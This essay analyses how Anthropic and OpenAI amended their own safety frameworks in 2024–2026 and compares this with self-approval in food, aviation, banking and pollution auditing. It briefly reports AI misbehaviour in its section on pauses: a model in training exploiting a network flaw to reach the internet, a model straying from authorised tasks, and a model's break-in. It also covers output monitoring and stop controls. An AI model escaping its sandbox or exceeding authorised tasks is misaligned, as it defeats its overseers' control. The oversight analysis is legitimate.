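Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put pairs of people in a simplified race. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The preregistered hypotheses failed. Players were no more cautious at 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done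 so. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, but this effect was weaker and depended on which factors the analysis included. Players risked only their own payoffs, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a rival than of how companies treat danger to the public.

Developers' own rules offer some support for the competition explanation. For example, Anthropic's promise of delay depends on its lead over rivals. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that OpenAI's framework accounts for competition in a way that makes the company more willing to release dangerous capabilities. Written exceptions like these show that developers plan for competition, though they don't prove that it determines a particular decision.

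A developer facing competition may still be choosing the rule it likes best, because a close rival can make a looser rule more attractive to it. It is harder to tell whether a rule changed because of competition or because leaders benefit from internal conflict. If a developer loosens a rule soon after a rival's release, either explanation could be right, because the release also gives the product team more to fight for.

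A rule that bound every developer equally would make it easier to tell whether the cause is competition or leaders who benefit from conflict. If competition is the cause, a developer should accept stricter limits once its rivals have to follow them too. If its leaders benefit from conflict, they should keep proposing more than their own product team would request wherever the rule leaves them a choice. Decisions that rivals can't exploit, such as which internal team runs a safety review, offer another test. Competition gives leaders no reason to propose a drastic change to those decisions, but leaders who gain when teams fight for their favour would still have one.

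## Have developers loosened their own rules when the rules began to bind?

Anthropic has amended its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since 2023. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and announced another rewrite in August 2026. These changes are the best public evidence of how developers use their power to amend their own rules, because anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

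A rule binds when it would stop or delay something the developer wants to do. A developer that loosens a rule at that moment may be serving itself, but it may also have learned from applying the rule for the first time that the rule was badly written. To judge a change, you need to know what the old text required, what the new text permits, and whether the old text would have stopped anything.

Most of Anthropic's amendments loosened some rules and tightened others. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers every version, and the table classifies the main changes as looser or stricter. Some of these classifications are a matter of judgement.

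| Date and version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 (2.0) | Full tests every six months instead of three | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; internal critics and outside experts comment on assessments |
| 31 March 2025 (2.1) | No duty to design the next safety level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 14 May 2025 (2.2) | Security standard covers fewer kinds of insider | |
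| 24 February 2026 (3.0) | No general commitment to pause; strongest security becomes a recommendation to the industry | Regular Risk Reports and public safety goals |
| 2 April 2026 (3.1) | Research threshold takes the more demanding of two possible readings | |
| 29 April 2026 (3.2) | | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 26 May 2026 (3.3) | Threshold for novel weapons probably harder to cross | |
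| 8 July 2026 (3.4) | Research threshold harder to cross; fewer staff see the full Risk Reports | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public report |

### Late tests and a narrower security standard

In 2024 Anthropic's own rules required it to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months, and it finished one round three days late. That October, a week before releasing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic disclosed the delay itself, and said that the extra days had produced better tests and that the short interval led to rushed work.

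The same review found three other lapses. Anthropic had replaced its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, though an update was arguably required. Some tests left out standard ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. The old policy also called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning while a model was still well short of the danger level, but the tests in one area weren't designed to provide it. Anthropic addressed three of the four lapses by changing the policy and the other by changing its own practice.

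None of this put anyone in much danger, and the longer interval may well have improved the tests. But when its practice differed from its rule, Anthropic mostly changed the rule.

The amendment of 14 May 2025 mattered more. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and began applying a package of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The package includes security against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any safeguards. Before the amendment, the only insiders the security standard did not require protection against were highly sophisticated ones whom a government had recruited or coerced. The amendment extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders and to everyone whom a government had compromised.

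Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that ASL-3 addresses the danger of many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak that works on everything than from theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a single employee who stole the weights and published them would give everyone an unguarded copy.

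The timing looks bad, since Anthropic narrowed a security standard days before having to meet it. But Anthropic did not say in the changelog whether its security would have failed the broader version. If its security already met that version, the amendment made no practical difference to the launch.

### The dropped pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It now commits to delay in only two situations. It will delay while it has a clear lead, and if every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay until its own protections are as good.

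The old commitment was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could always have lowered its protections in response to a rival. Williams and Freund trace this exception through the earlier versions of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection that it could lower, whereas it now starts from a lower level and promises to raise it if its competitors do the same or if it is clearly ahead.

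This is still a loosening, because breaking a famous public promise would have been embarrassing and might have brought in regulators. Disclosing high risk in a report and going ahead anyway will attract less attention. Anthropic also stopped promising security strong enough to keep governments from stealing its models' weights, though it kept the protections it already had. It now recommends such security for the whole industry.

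Anthropic defends itself partly by saying it worries that careless rivals would set the pace if it paused. It acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

It also argues that the old thresholds had given the company a reason not to find that a model had crossed them, since that finding could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. The public may then get a misleading picture of the risk. The evidence was rarely clear enough to settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests of knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

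Anthropic's argument about the burden a finding places on it implies that it has a conflict of interest. A company in this position could let somebody else make the finding or reduce the burden that follows from it. Anthropic reduced the burden, which should make honest findings more likely but also gives them fewer consequences.

Williams and Freund were at first "rather negative" about the new version but became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They thought keeping the promise and then using the exception would have been worse, because Anthropic would have had a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of what the company will do. They also think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone, such as minimum spending on its safety goals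 or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. Their main worry about other companies is that those companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

### A research threshold that kept moving

Anthropic's thresholds for AI that automates AI research are the best evidence that a rule changed as it began to bind. Until February 2026, Anthropic had two such thresholds. A model crossed the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have had to publish an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how the company had dealt with them.

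On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the lower threshold. It added that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its rules, which dropped the lower threshold and kept only a version of the higher one. That threshold required AI that could fit two years of progress into one.

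Anthropic kept more of its obligation than this suggests. It had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for its most capable future models, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The new Risk Reports may cover much of the same ground. But Anthropic did replace an obligation tied to a threshold it could barely rule out crossing with one tied to a more distant threshold.

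Anthropic then revised the new threshold twice. In April it explained that progress itself had to double, not just the productivity of its researchers. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement. Researchers who get twice as much done won't necessarily achieve that, because they may run short of computing power or good ideas.

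In the July revision, Anthropic decided that AI tools don't meet the threshold if they only offset a slowdown. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI tools restore the old pace, they have doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but nobody outside would notice any acceleration. Anthropic argued that the threshold is meant to catch the start of a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and that steady progress might continue without one. The reasoning is sensible, but the change again lets models do more before they cross the threshold.

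METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then examined the question with access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, one week after the July revision, was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

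METR found that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

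Five days after METR's review, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the documents Anthropic filed to sell shares. In an earlier filing, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because both expected and observed doublings count. The day before that filing, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold on its own.

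The declaration is some evidence for Anthropic's defence of the rewrite. Anthropic had said it would be easier to admit crossing a threshold that didn't force it to stop, and it then admitted crossing one it might have kept disputing. But it was also under other pressures, since METR had just published its doubts and a company selling shares can get into serious legal trouble for misleading investors. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), trading was due to begin nine days later.

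### The revised weapons threshold

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026. The old wording covered models that could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a record of changes to companies' terms. The new wording requires a model to be able to replace the experts. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs. A model crosses the threshold if it lets that team develop and use a weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19 without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, as the team would otherwise have to do.

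Anthropic calls the change a clarification. It looks more like a higher bar, because a model could save a team years of work and still leave it needing the specialist. In one respect the new wording lowers the bar, because the team it describes has more money and so needs less help from the model.

Two weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and judged that neither had crossed the threshold. It acknowledged in the system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That would be a strong argument that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold if it were still about assistance, but it isn't enough now that the threshold is about replacing specialists.

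However, Anthropic had little to gain from avoiding the finding. Under the current policy, Anthropic commits to two things if a model crosses the threshold: extending its ASL-3 protections to a wider range of uses, and giving policymakers recommendations on how to detect such threats early. The expensive measures, such as much stronger security, are only recommendations for the whole industry. The revision may have prevented an alarming headline around a launch, but the launch could probably have gone ahead without the revision.

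### OpenAI's exception for rivals and its unfinished rule

OpenAI published its rewritten framework in April 2025, the day before it released its o3 model. It added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Under OpenAI's conditions, it must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

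The clause loosens OpenAI's rules on paper, and it resembles the exception Anthropic had written six months earlier. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, so using the clause without announcing it would itself break the rules.

Other parts of the rewrite had a more immediate effect. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and left it to its usage rules and model behavior guidelines. It also made several other dangers subjects for research, with no thresholds that could delay a release. These include models that copy themselves, undermine safeguards or deliberately underperform on tests. OpenAI explained that it still had to work out how these dangers might arise and how to test for them. That is a fair reason not to set precise thresholds, but it means no rule covers these dangers in the meantime.

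*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI also hadn't specified what protections a model at Critical, its highest level, would need. This didn't matter while no model was near that level. By August 2026 Astra was close to it, so OpenAI had to work out the standard while the model that had to meet it was waiting for release.

OpenAI's conduct that month doesn't look like an attempt to avoid the rule. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed the company's suspicion about Astra on 7 August, the day after OpenAI reached it. From the same day, OpenAI monitored every use of Astra that involved tools. According to Constantin, the monitoring software samples everything the model produces and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

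OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives Astra and the Hugging Face break-in as the two reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its rules the same day, clearly in response to a rule that had begun to bind. Outsiders cannot tell whether the rewrite will loosen that rule until OpenAI publishes the new text.

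### Pauses and withheld releases

Both companies also stopped or delayed their own work in 2026. Anthropic said in August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills. OpenAI paused some of its training that summer. In September it halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, after a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to get limited access to the internet on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also gave up the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which reportedly didn't keep reliably to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

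Anthropic went further in November, after declaring that its research threshold had been met. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. In the same announcement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. He said the training delay was not caused by a safety incident, and that it had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

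These decisions had commercial costs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it accepted losses against its competitors when it stopped training in September. Outsiders cannot measure these costs, and both companies have an interest in describing them as large. Still, a company that cared only about releasing models would probably not have stopped training for 11 days.

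A developer's motives for making costly safety choices may still be mixed. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed the commitments dropped in version 3.0 among the company's failings. Amodei replied with a list of expensive choices, including a delay to Mythos and very aggressive filtering of biological questions. thezvi accepts that these choices were costly, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the decision. For example, a break-in by a company's own model is a good commercial reason to stop and fix security.

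Executives made most of these pauses on their own judgement, not because a published threshold required them. That is to their credit, and it means the companies can be more cautious than their written rules suggest. It also means the same executives decide when a pause ends, as when OpenAI restarted after 11 days because it was itself satisfied.

Anthropic has also kept some of its stricter promises under the policy. It publicly set a goal of building a system that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic reached this goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result, but it had said in advance that it was only moderately confident of succeeding.

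### Why timing alone cannot show motive

Companies that often amend their policies and release models will sometimes make an amendment two weeks before a launch by chance, even though the timing looks suspicious. Suppose a developer releases a model every 60 days and amends its policy on random dates. Any one amendment has a 23% chance of falling within the 14 days before a release. With eight amendments, the chance that at least one does is about 88%.

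Amendments also cluster before launches for innocent reasons. People read a rule most closely when they have to apply it, and then notice that it is vague or covers the wrong cases. A long gap between an amendment and a launch does not prove that the amendment was innocent either. A developer that expects a rule to bind can change it months ahead, and Anthropic openly restructured its policy before its models reached the higher levels.

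Anthropic changed its research threshold three times in 2026 and its weapons threshold once, and each change seems to have made the threshold harder to cross. If honest corrections were equally likely to go either way, all four would do this only about 6% of the time. That figure overstates the case, because three of the changes concern one threshold and aren't independent. A developer also notices a threshold that is too easy to cross sooner than one that is too hard, because the first sets off false alarms and the second sets off none. Even so, this pattern gives an outside reader more reason to worry than any single date does.

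Anthropic could have provided better evidence by assessing Mythos 5 against both the old and new wording of the weapons threshold and publishing both results. If the results had agreed, it would hardly matter that the amendment came two weeks before the launch.

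## What happened in other industries that approved their own work?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's amendments are hard to judge because nobody outside can see what a disinterested reviewer would have decided. In some older industries, researchers have been able to compare companies' decisions with those of a disinterested reviewer, at least in part. American food companies declare their own ingredients safe, Boeing employees certify aircraft on the government's behalf, large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. The evidence gets stronger in that order. For food, researchers have mainly counted who makes the decisions, while for pollution they ran a randomised trial in which someone other than the factory chose and paid the auditor.

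### Food ingredients that their makers declare safe

In 1958 Congress required companies to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before using a new food additive. It exempted any substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe, with ingredients such as salt and vinegar in mind. The exemption, known as GRAS, now covers novel ingredients because the FDA lets manufacturers decide for themselves that an ingredient qualifies, and they don't have to tell the FDA. According to Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026), companies had put at least 1,000 substances on the market without notifying the FDA by 2011, and had sent it more than 1,200 voluntary notices by March 2025.

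An ingredient is safe if there is "a reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that it isn't harmful in its intended use. This standard is loose, so the result depends heavily on which scientists the company asks. Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, checked who had made the safety determination in each of 451 voluntary notices. Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini (2023), in *Out of balance*, did the same for 403 later notices.

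| Who made the determination | 1997–2012 | 2015–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 22% | 30% |
| An employee of a consulting firm the manufacturer hired | 13% | 13% |
| A panel that the manufacturer or its consultants chose | 64% | 57% |

In the earlier period, no manufacturer used a standing panel selected by a third party, which Neltner and colleagues regard as the arrangement least open to conflicts of interest apart from review by the FDA itself. One person sat on 128 of the 290 panels, and 225 panels included at least one of the ten busiest members. A panellist who hopes to be hired again has a reason not to object. Neltner and colleagues acknowledge a more innocent explanation for the repeat appointments, which is that experienced panellists know the procedure and the FDA may question their work less often.

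These studies count relationships, which establishes that the conflict of interest is nearly universal in this system but not how many unsafe ingredients were approved because of it. Neither study compares the panels' verdicts with those of independent experts, and neither covers the ingredients that companies never reported. Three of the 2013 study's six authors worked for the Pew Charitable Trusts, and NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* noted that several food safety experts had challenged the study.

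Advice on its own seems to have changed little. In 2017 the FDA published draft guidance recommending, among other things, that the people who organise a panel shouldn't sit on it. Matouskova and colleagues found that none of the panels from the following three years followed the recommendations, and they saw no difference between panels from before and after the guidance. A managing partner at one consulting firm often sat on the panels it convened.

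A company that does consult the FDA can also avoid an unwelcome answer. If the FDA raises doubts, the company can ask it to stop reviewing the notice, and can then keep selling the ingredient. In the agenda-setter model, the school board could ask for more when the voters had a bad fallback. Here, the fallback when a review is left unfinished is that the company keeps selling the ingredient, which is what it wanted in the first place.

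The FDA can still act against an ingredient it considers unsafe, but it has to find out about it first. In 2010, after reports of deaths and serious injuries among young drinkers, the FDA asked four companies whether they had determined that adding caffeine to alcohol was safe. None had, and all four appear to have removed the caffeine after warning letters. Neltner and colleagues found no other case between 1997 and 2012 in which the FDA had asked to see a safety determination that a company hadn't submitted.

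Reform is under way, but manufacturers would still make the decision. The FDA's proposed rule, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), came out on 11 August and is open for comment until 9 December. It would require companies to notify the FDA of their safety conclusions. For ingredients already on the market, a company could send abbreviated information during the first year. Companies could keep selling before and during the FDA's review, and Mondaq's *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) explains that a company that failed to notify would be more likely to face scrutiny but would not be banned automatically. Sherman (2026) reported in *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* that FDA officials repeated in October that the exemption from approval would stay.

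A court may strike down even this. AGG's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026) points out that in 2016 the FDA said it lacked express authority to make companies submit notices.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not the manufacturer, writes the standard. The FAA then authorises some manufacturers' employees to check designs and finished aircraft against it. At Boeing these employees form a separate unit that represents the FAA, though Boeing pays them. Boeing's ordinary engineers supply the data, the unit decides whether the data meet the standard, and the FAA supervises and audits the unit.

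Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

Democratic staff of the House of Representatives' transport committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's MCAS software switched on by mistake, and considered the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but didn't report it to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied perceived undue pressure and 29%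 worried about the consequences of reporting it, which suggests why such people might keep quiet.

Levin's (2020) *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* reports that investigators blamed failures by Boeing's engineers, deception by the company and serious errors in government oversight. Delegation alone is therefore too simple an explanation for the crashes. Even if the FAA had delegated nothing, it would still have needed Boeing's test data. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* quotes the report as finding that Boeing withheld "crucial information" from the FAA, and adds that the committee's Republicans called the report partisan.

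Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the people a manufacturer picks for its certification unit. It can't delegate checks on critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and penalises managers who interfere with the unit's work. But Boeing still pays the unit's members. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the same law found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had made it harder for managers to retaliate against members, but that they could still do so through decisions on pay and layoffs.

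The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates, the last check that each new aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. It did so for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, the second time because of production defects. According to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), on the aviation blog View from the Wing, FAA officials tried to return the job to Boeing in August 2023, but the transport department's inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria and, for the 787, had relied on only three inspections. The plan stalled after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

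The FAA was more careful when it next let Boeing issue certificates for its own aircraft. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of the aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reports that their findings on production quality were comparable over eight months. On 20 July 2026, it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

Taking turns with the regulator is a good way to test a company that checks its own work, because the FAA's weeks provide a baseline from the same factories. But Boeing knew that its performance would decide whether it got the job back, and FAA inspectors were watching throughout, so the trial is weaker evidence of how Boeing's unit will behave in three years. The trial also concerned whether Boeing builds aircraft according to the design, whereas the fault behind the two crashes was in the design itself.

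### Banks that estimate their own risks

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Capital is expensive, so banks generally prefer to hold less. Older rules set fixed amounts for broad types of loan. Since the mid-2000s, the Basel rules, drafted by an international committee of bank supervisors, have let large banks use their own statistical models instead. The bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and a formula in the rules converts the estimate into a capital requirement. Supervisors must approve the model before the bank can use it.

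A small change in a bank's estimate of default risk can be worth a lot of money. Under the Basel II formula for corporate loans, with standard values for the other inputs, a bank must hold about €7.4 million of capital against a €100 million loan if it puts the chance of default at 1%, and about €9.2 million if it puts it at 2%. A bank that reports 1% when the true chance is 2% therefore holds about a fifth less capital than it should.

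Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used records of individual loans to test whether German banks did this. Germany introduced the models in stages, so some loans were under the new approach while others were still under the old one. The economists could check the banks' estimates against the defaults that followed. They could also compare the two groups of loans under the same economic conditions, which helps to rule out a recession as the whole explanation.

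The banks underestimated default rates. In a working-paper version, Behn and colleagues found that the estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rate. Loans made under the models defaulted more often and lost more money than other loans, yet had lower capital requirements.

Two further findings make it less likely that the low estimates were honest mistakes, even though the models were new. Banks that had more to gain from low estimates underreported risk by more. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans under the models, which suggests that their lending staff knew these loans were riskier than the figures sent to the regulator implied. That knowledge was the justification for letting banks make the estimates, but they used it to set interest rates and not to set capital.

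Behn and colleagues concluded that simpler and more transparent rules would work better. The Basel Committee went partly in that direction in December 2017. It withdrew the most flexible type of model for loans to large companies and to other banks, and set minimum values for some estimates. It also set a floor for a bank's total requirement at 72.5% of what the standard, model-free weights would produce. The European Union began phasing in the floor in 2025 and is due to reach the full level in 2030.

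The floor limits how much a bank can gain from low risk estimates, but it doesn't ensure that those estimates are honest. Suppose every loan in a bank's portfolio were like the €100 million loan above, and the standard approach required €8 million for each. The floor would then be €5.8 million for each loan. The bank that reports 1% instead of 2% holds €7.4 million, so the floor wouldn't affect it. A floor like this catches only extremely optimistic estimates, so the supervisor still has to find the moderately optimistic ones.

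### Pollution auditors whom the factory pays

Large industrial plants in Gujarat have to submit a yearly environmental audit by an outside firm. The regulator set the emission limits and could punish plants that exceeded them. Until the trial, the only part of this system that each plant controlled was choosing and paying its auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. The evaluation body 3ie gives the sample as 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, of which 233 entered a new system and the rest kept the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

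- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements, taken at plants in both groups, showed that about 59% of those plants actually did. The auditors' reported readings bunched just under the limit, and some auditors seem not to have taken the readings at all.

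Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. The plants then cut their emissions modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely plants' emissions vary), even though the emission limits hadn't changed. Truthful reports gave the worst polluters more reason to fear the regulator.

Because the plants that entered the new system were chosen at random, the difference between the groups is much better evidence of cause than anything from food, aircraft or banking. But the reforms were introduced together. Random assignment of auditors removed their incentive to please a client who might hire them again, the central fee removed the pressure to cut corners, and the repeat visits created a risk of being caught. The main comparison doesn't show how much each reform contributed, or whether a cheaper version with only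 the central pool would have worked nearly as well.

### Who drafted, who approved and who paid

None of these companies had all the powers that OpenAI used when it released Astra.

| | Who wrote the standard | Who decided whether a case met it | Who chose and paid the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food ingredients | Congress and the FDA, in very general terms | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
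| Boeing aircraft | The FAA | Boeing's unit for delegated work, the FAA for the rest | Boeing; since the 2020 law the FAA must approve the unit's members |
| Bank capital | The Basel Committee and national regulators | The bank estimated the risk with a model that its supervisor had approved | The bank |
| Gujarat, old system | The regulator | The regulator, relying on the auditor's report | The plant |
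| Gujarat, new system | The regulator | The regulator, relying on the auditor's report | Random assignment and a central pool |

The aircraft and pollution cases involve only approval and verification. Food and banking come closer to drafting. A food company applies a standard so general that choosing the evidence and the experts amounts to writing much of the test. A bank designs the model that supplies the inputs to the regulator's formula, although a supervisor has to accept the model first. Unlike an AI developer, neither can rewrite the underlying rule when it becomes inconvenient.

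The cases therefore can't show whether combining drafting with approval is worse than approval alone. Researchers would need to compare similar companies under similar rules, only some of which could amend those rules. The cases also don't test Epstein and Nitzan's theorem, because nobody in them profits from a lobbying fight as the theorem's politician does. A bank that skews its estimates in its own favor is more like the monopoly that sets its own price.

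The findings from Gujarat and German banking are hard to dismiss on the narrower question of who picks and pays the checker. The banks' internal staff and the Gujarat auditors erred in the direction that suited whoever paid them. In Gujarat, the reports became far more accurate when someone other than the audited company paid the auditors and checked their work. Being a separate firm doesn't make an auditor independent, and under the old system in Gujarat it did very little to keep the reports accurate. The 737 MAX shows that it is also a mistake to assume a public body will catch what the company misses.

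### Why regulators delegate anyway

Regulators in all these industries have kept some form of self-checking, partly because companies lobby for it and partly because manufacturers usually know more than regulators do. According to View from the Wing, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, with historically fewer than 100 assigned to Boeing, while Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers. The FAA couldn't repeat all of Boeing's work even if Congress gave it several times the staff. The FAA also argues that its inspectors can now spend less time on routine certificates and more on finding problems earlier in production.

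The FDA's history shows how slow outside review can be. According to *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?*, the FDA and an expert committee reviewed only slightly more than 400 substances before the FDA abandoned the effort. Between 2015 and 2020, the FDA completed 403 notices, or about 67 a year. At that rate, it would need about 15 years to review the roughly 1,000 ingredients that companies never reported, even if it reviewed nothing new. This comparison is rough because companies decided how many notices to send. Still, the FDA expects to receive more notices, and its proposed rule would allow up to 360 days for each review, including extensions. National Law Review's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026) notes that the FDA used to oppose compulsory notices, arguing that they would take too many resources.

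Banks' models have a similar justification. A fixed rule that requires the same capital for every company loan encourages a bank to lend to risky companies, because those loans earn more interest and require no more capital than safe ones. Basing the requirement on an estimate of each borrower's risk would correct that if the bank reported the estimate honestly.

Expertise is a strong reason to let the company do the work but a weaker reason to let it approve the result. The German banks apparently could tell which loans were riskier, since they priced them accordingly, and the auditors in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions accurately when they had a reason to. In both cases the experts lacked a reason to report what they knew. Repeating a random sample of the work, as in Gujarat, provides such a reason and needs far fewer staff than repeating all of it. The argument that self-approval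 is faster is harder to answer this way, because even a small sample takes time, and a company with a finished product loses money while it waits.

### What does not carry over to AI

The Gujarat trial worked because there is a settled way to measure pollution. An engineer can return to the same chimney with the same type of instrument, and the new reading should roughly match the first auditor's. Tests of AI models are much less standardised. Two competent teams can get different results from the same model because one wrote better prompts or gave it more time and tools, so the difference doesn't show that either team was dishonest. For some of the most important thresholds, there is no agreed way to measure whether they have been reached. METR and Anthropic had access to much of the same private data and could still reasonably disagree about whether AI research was moving twice as fast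 as it otherwise would have.

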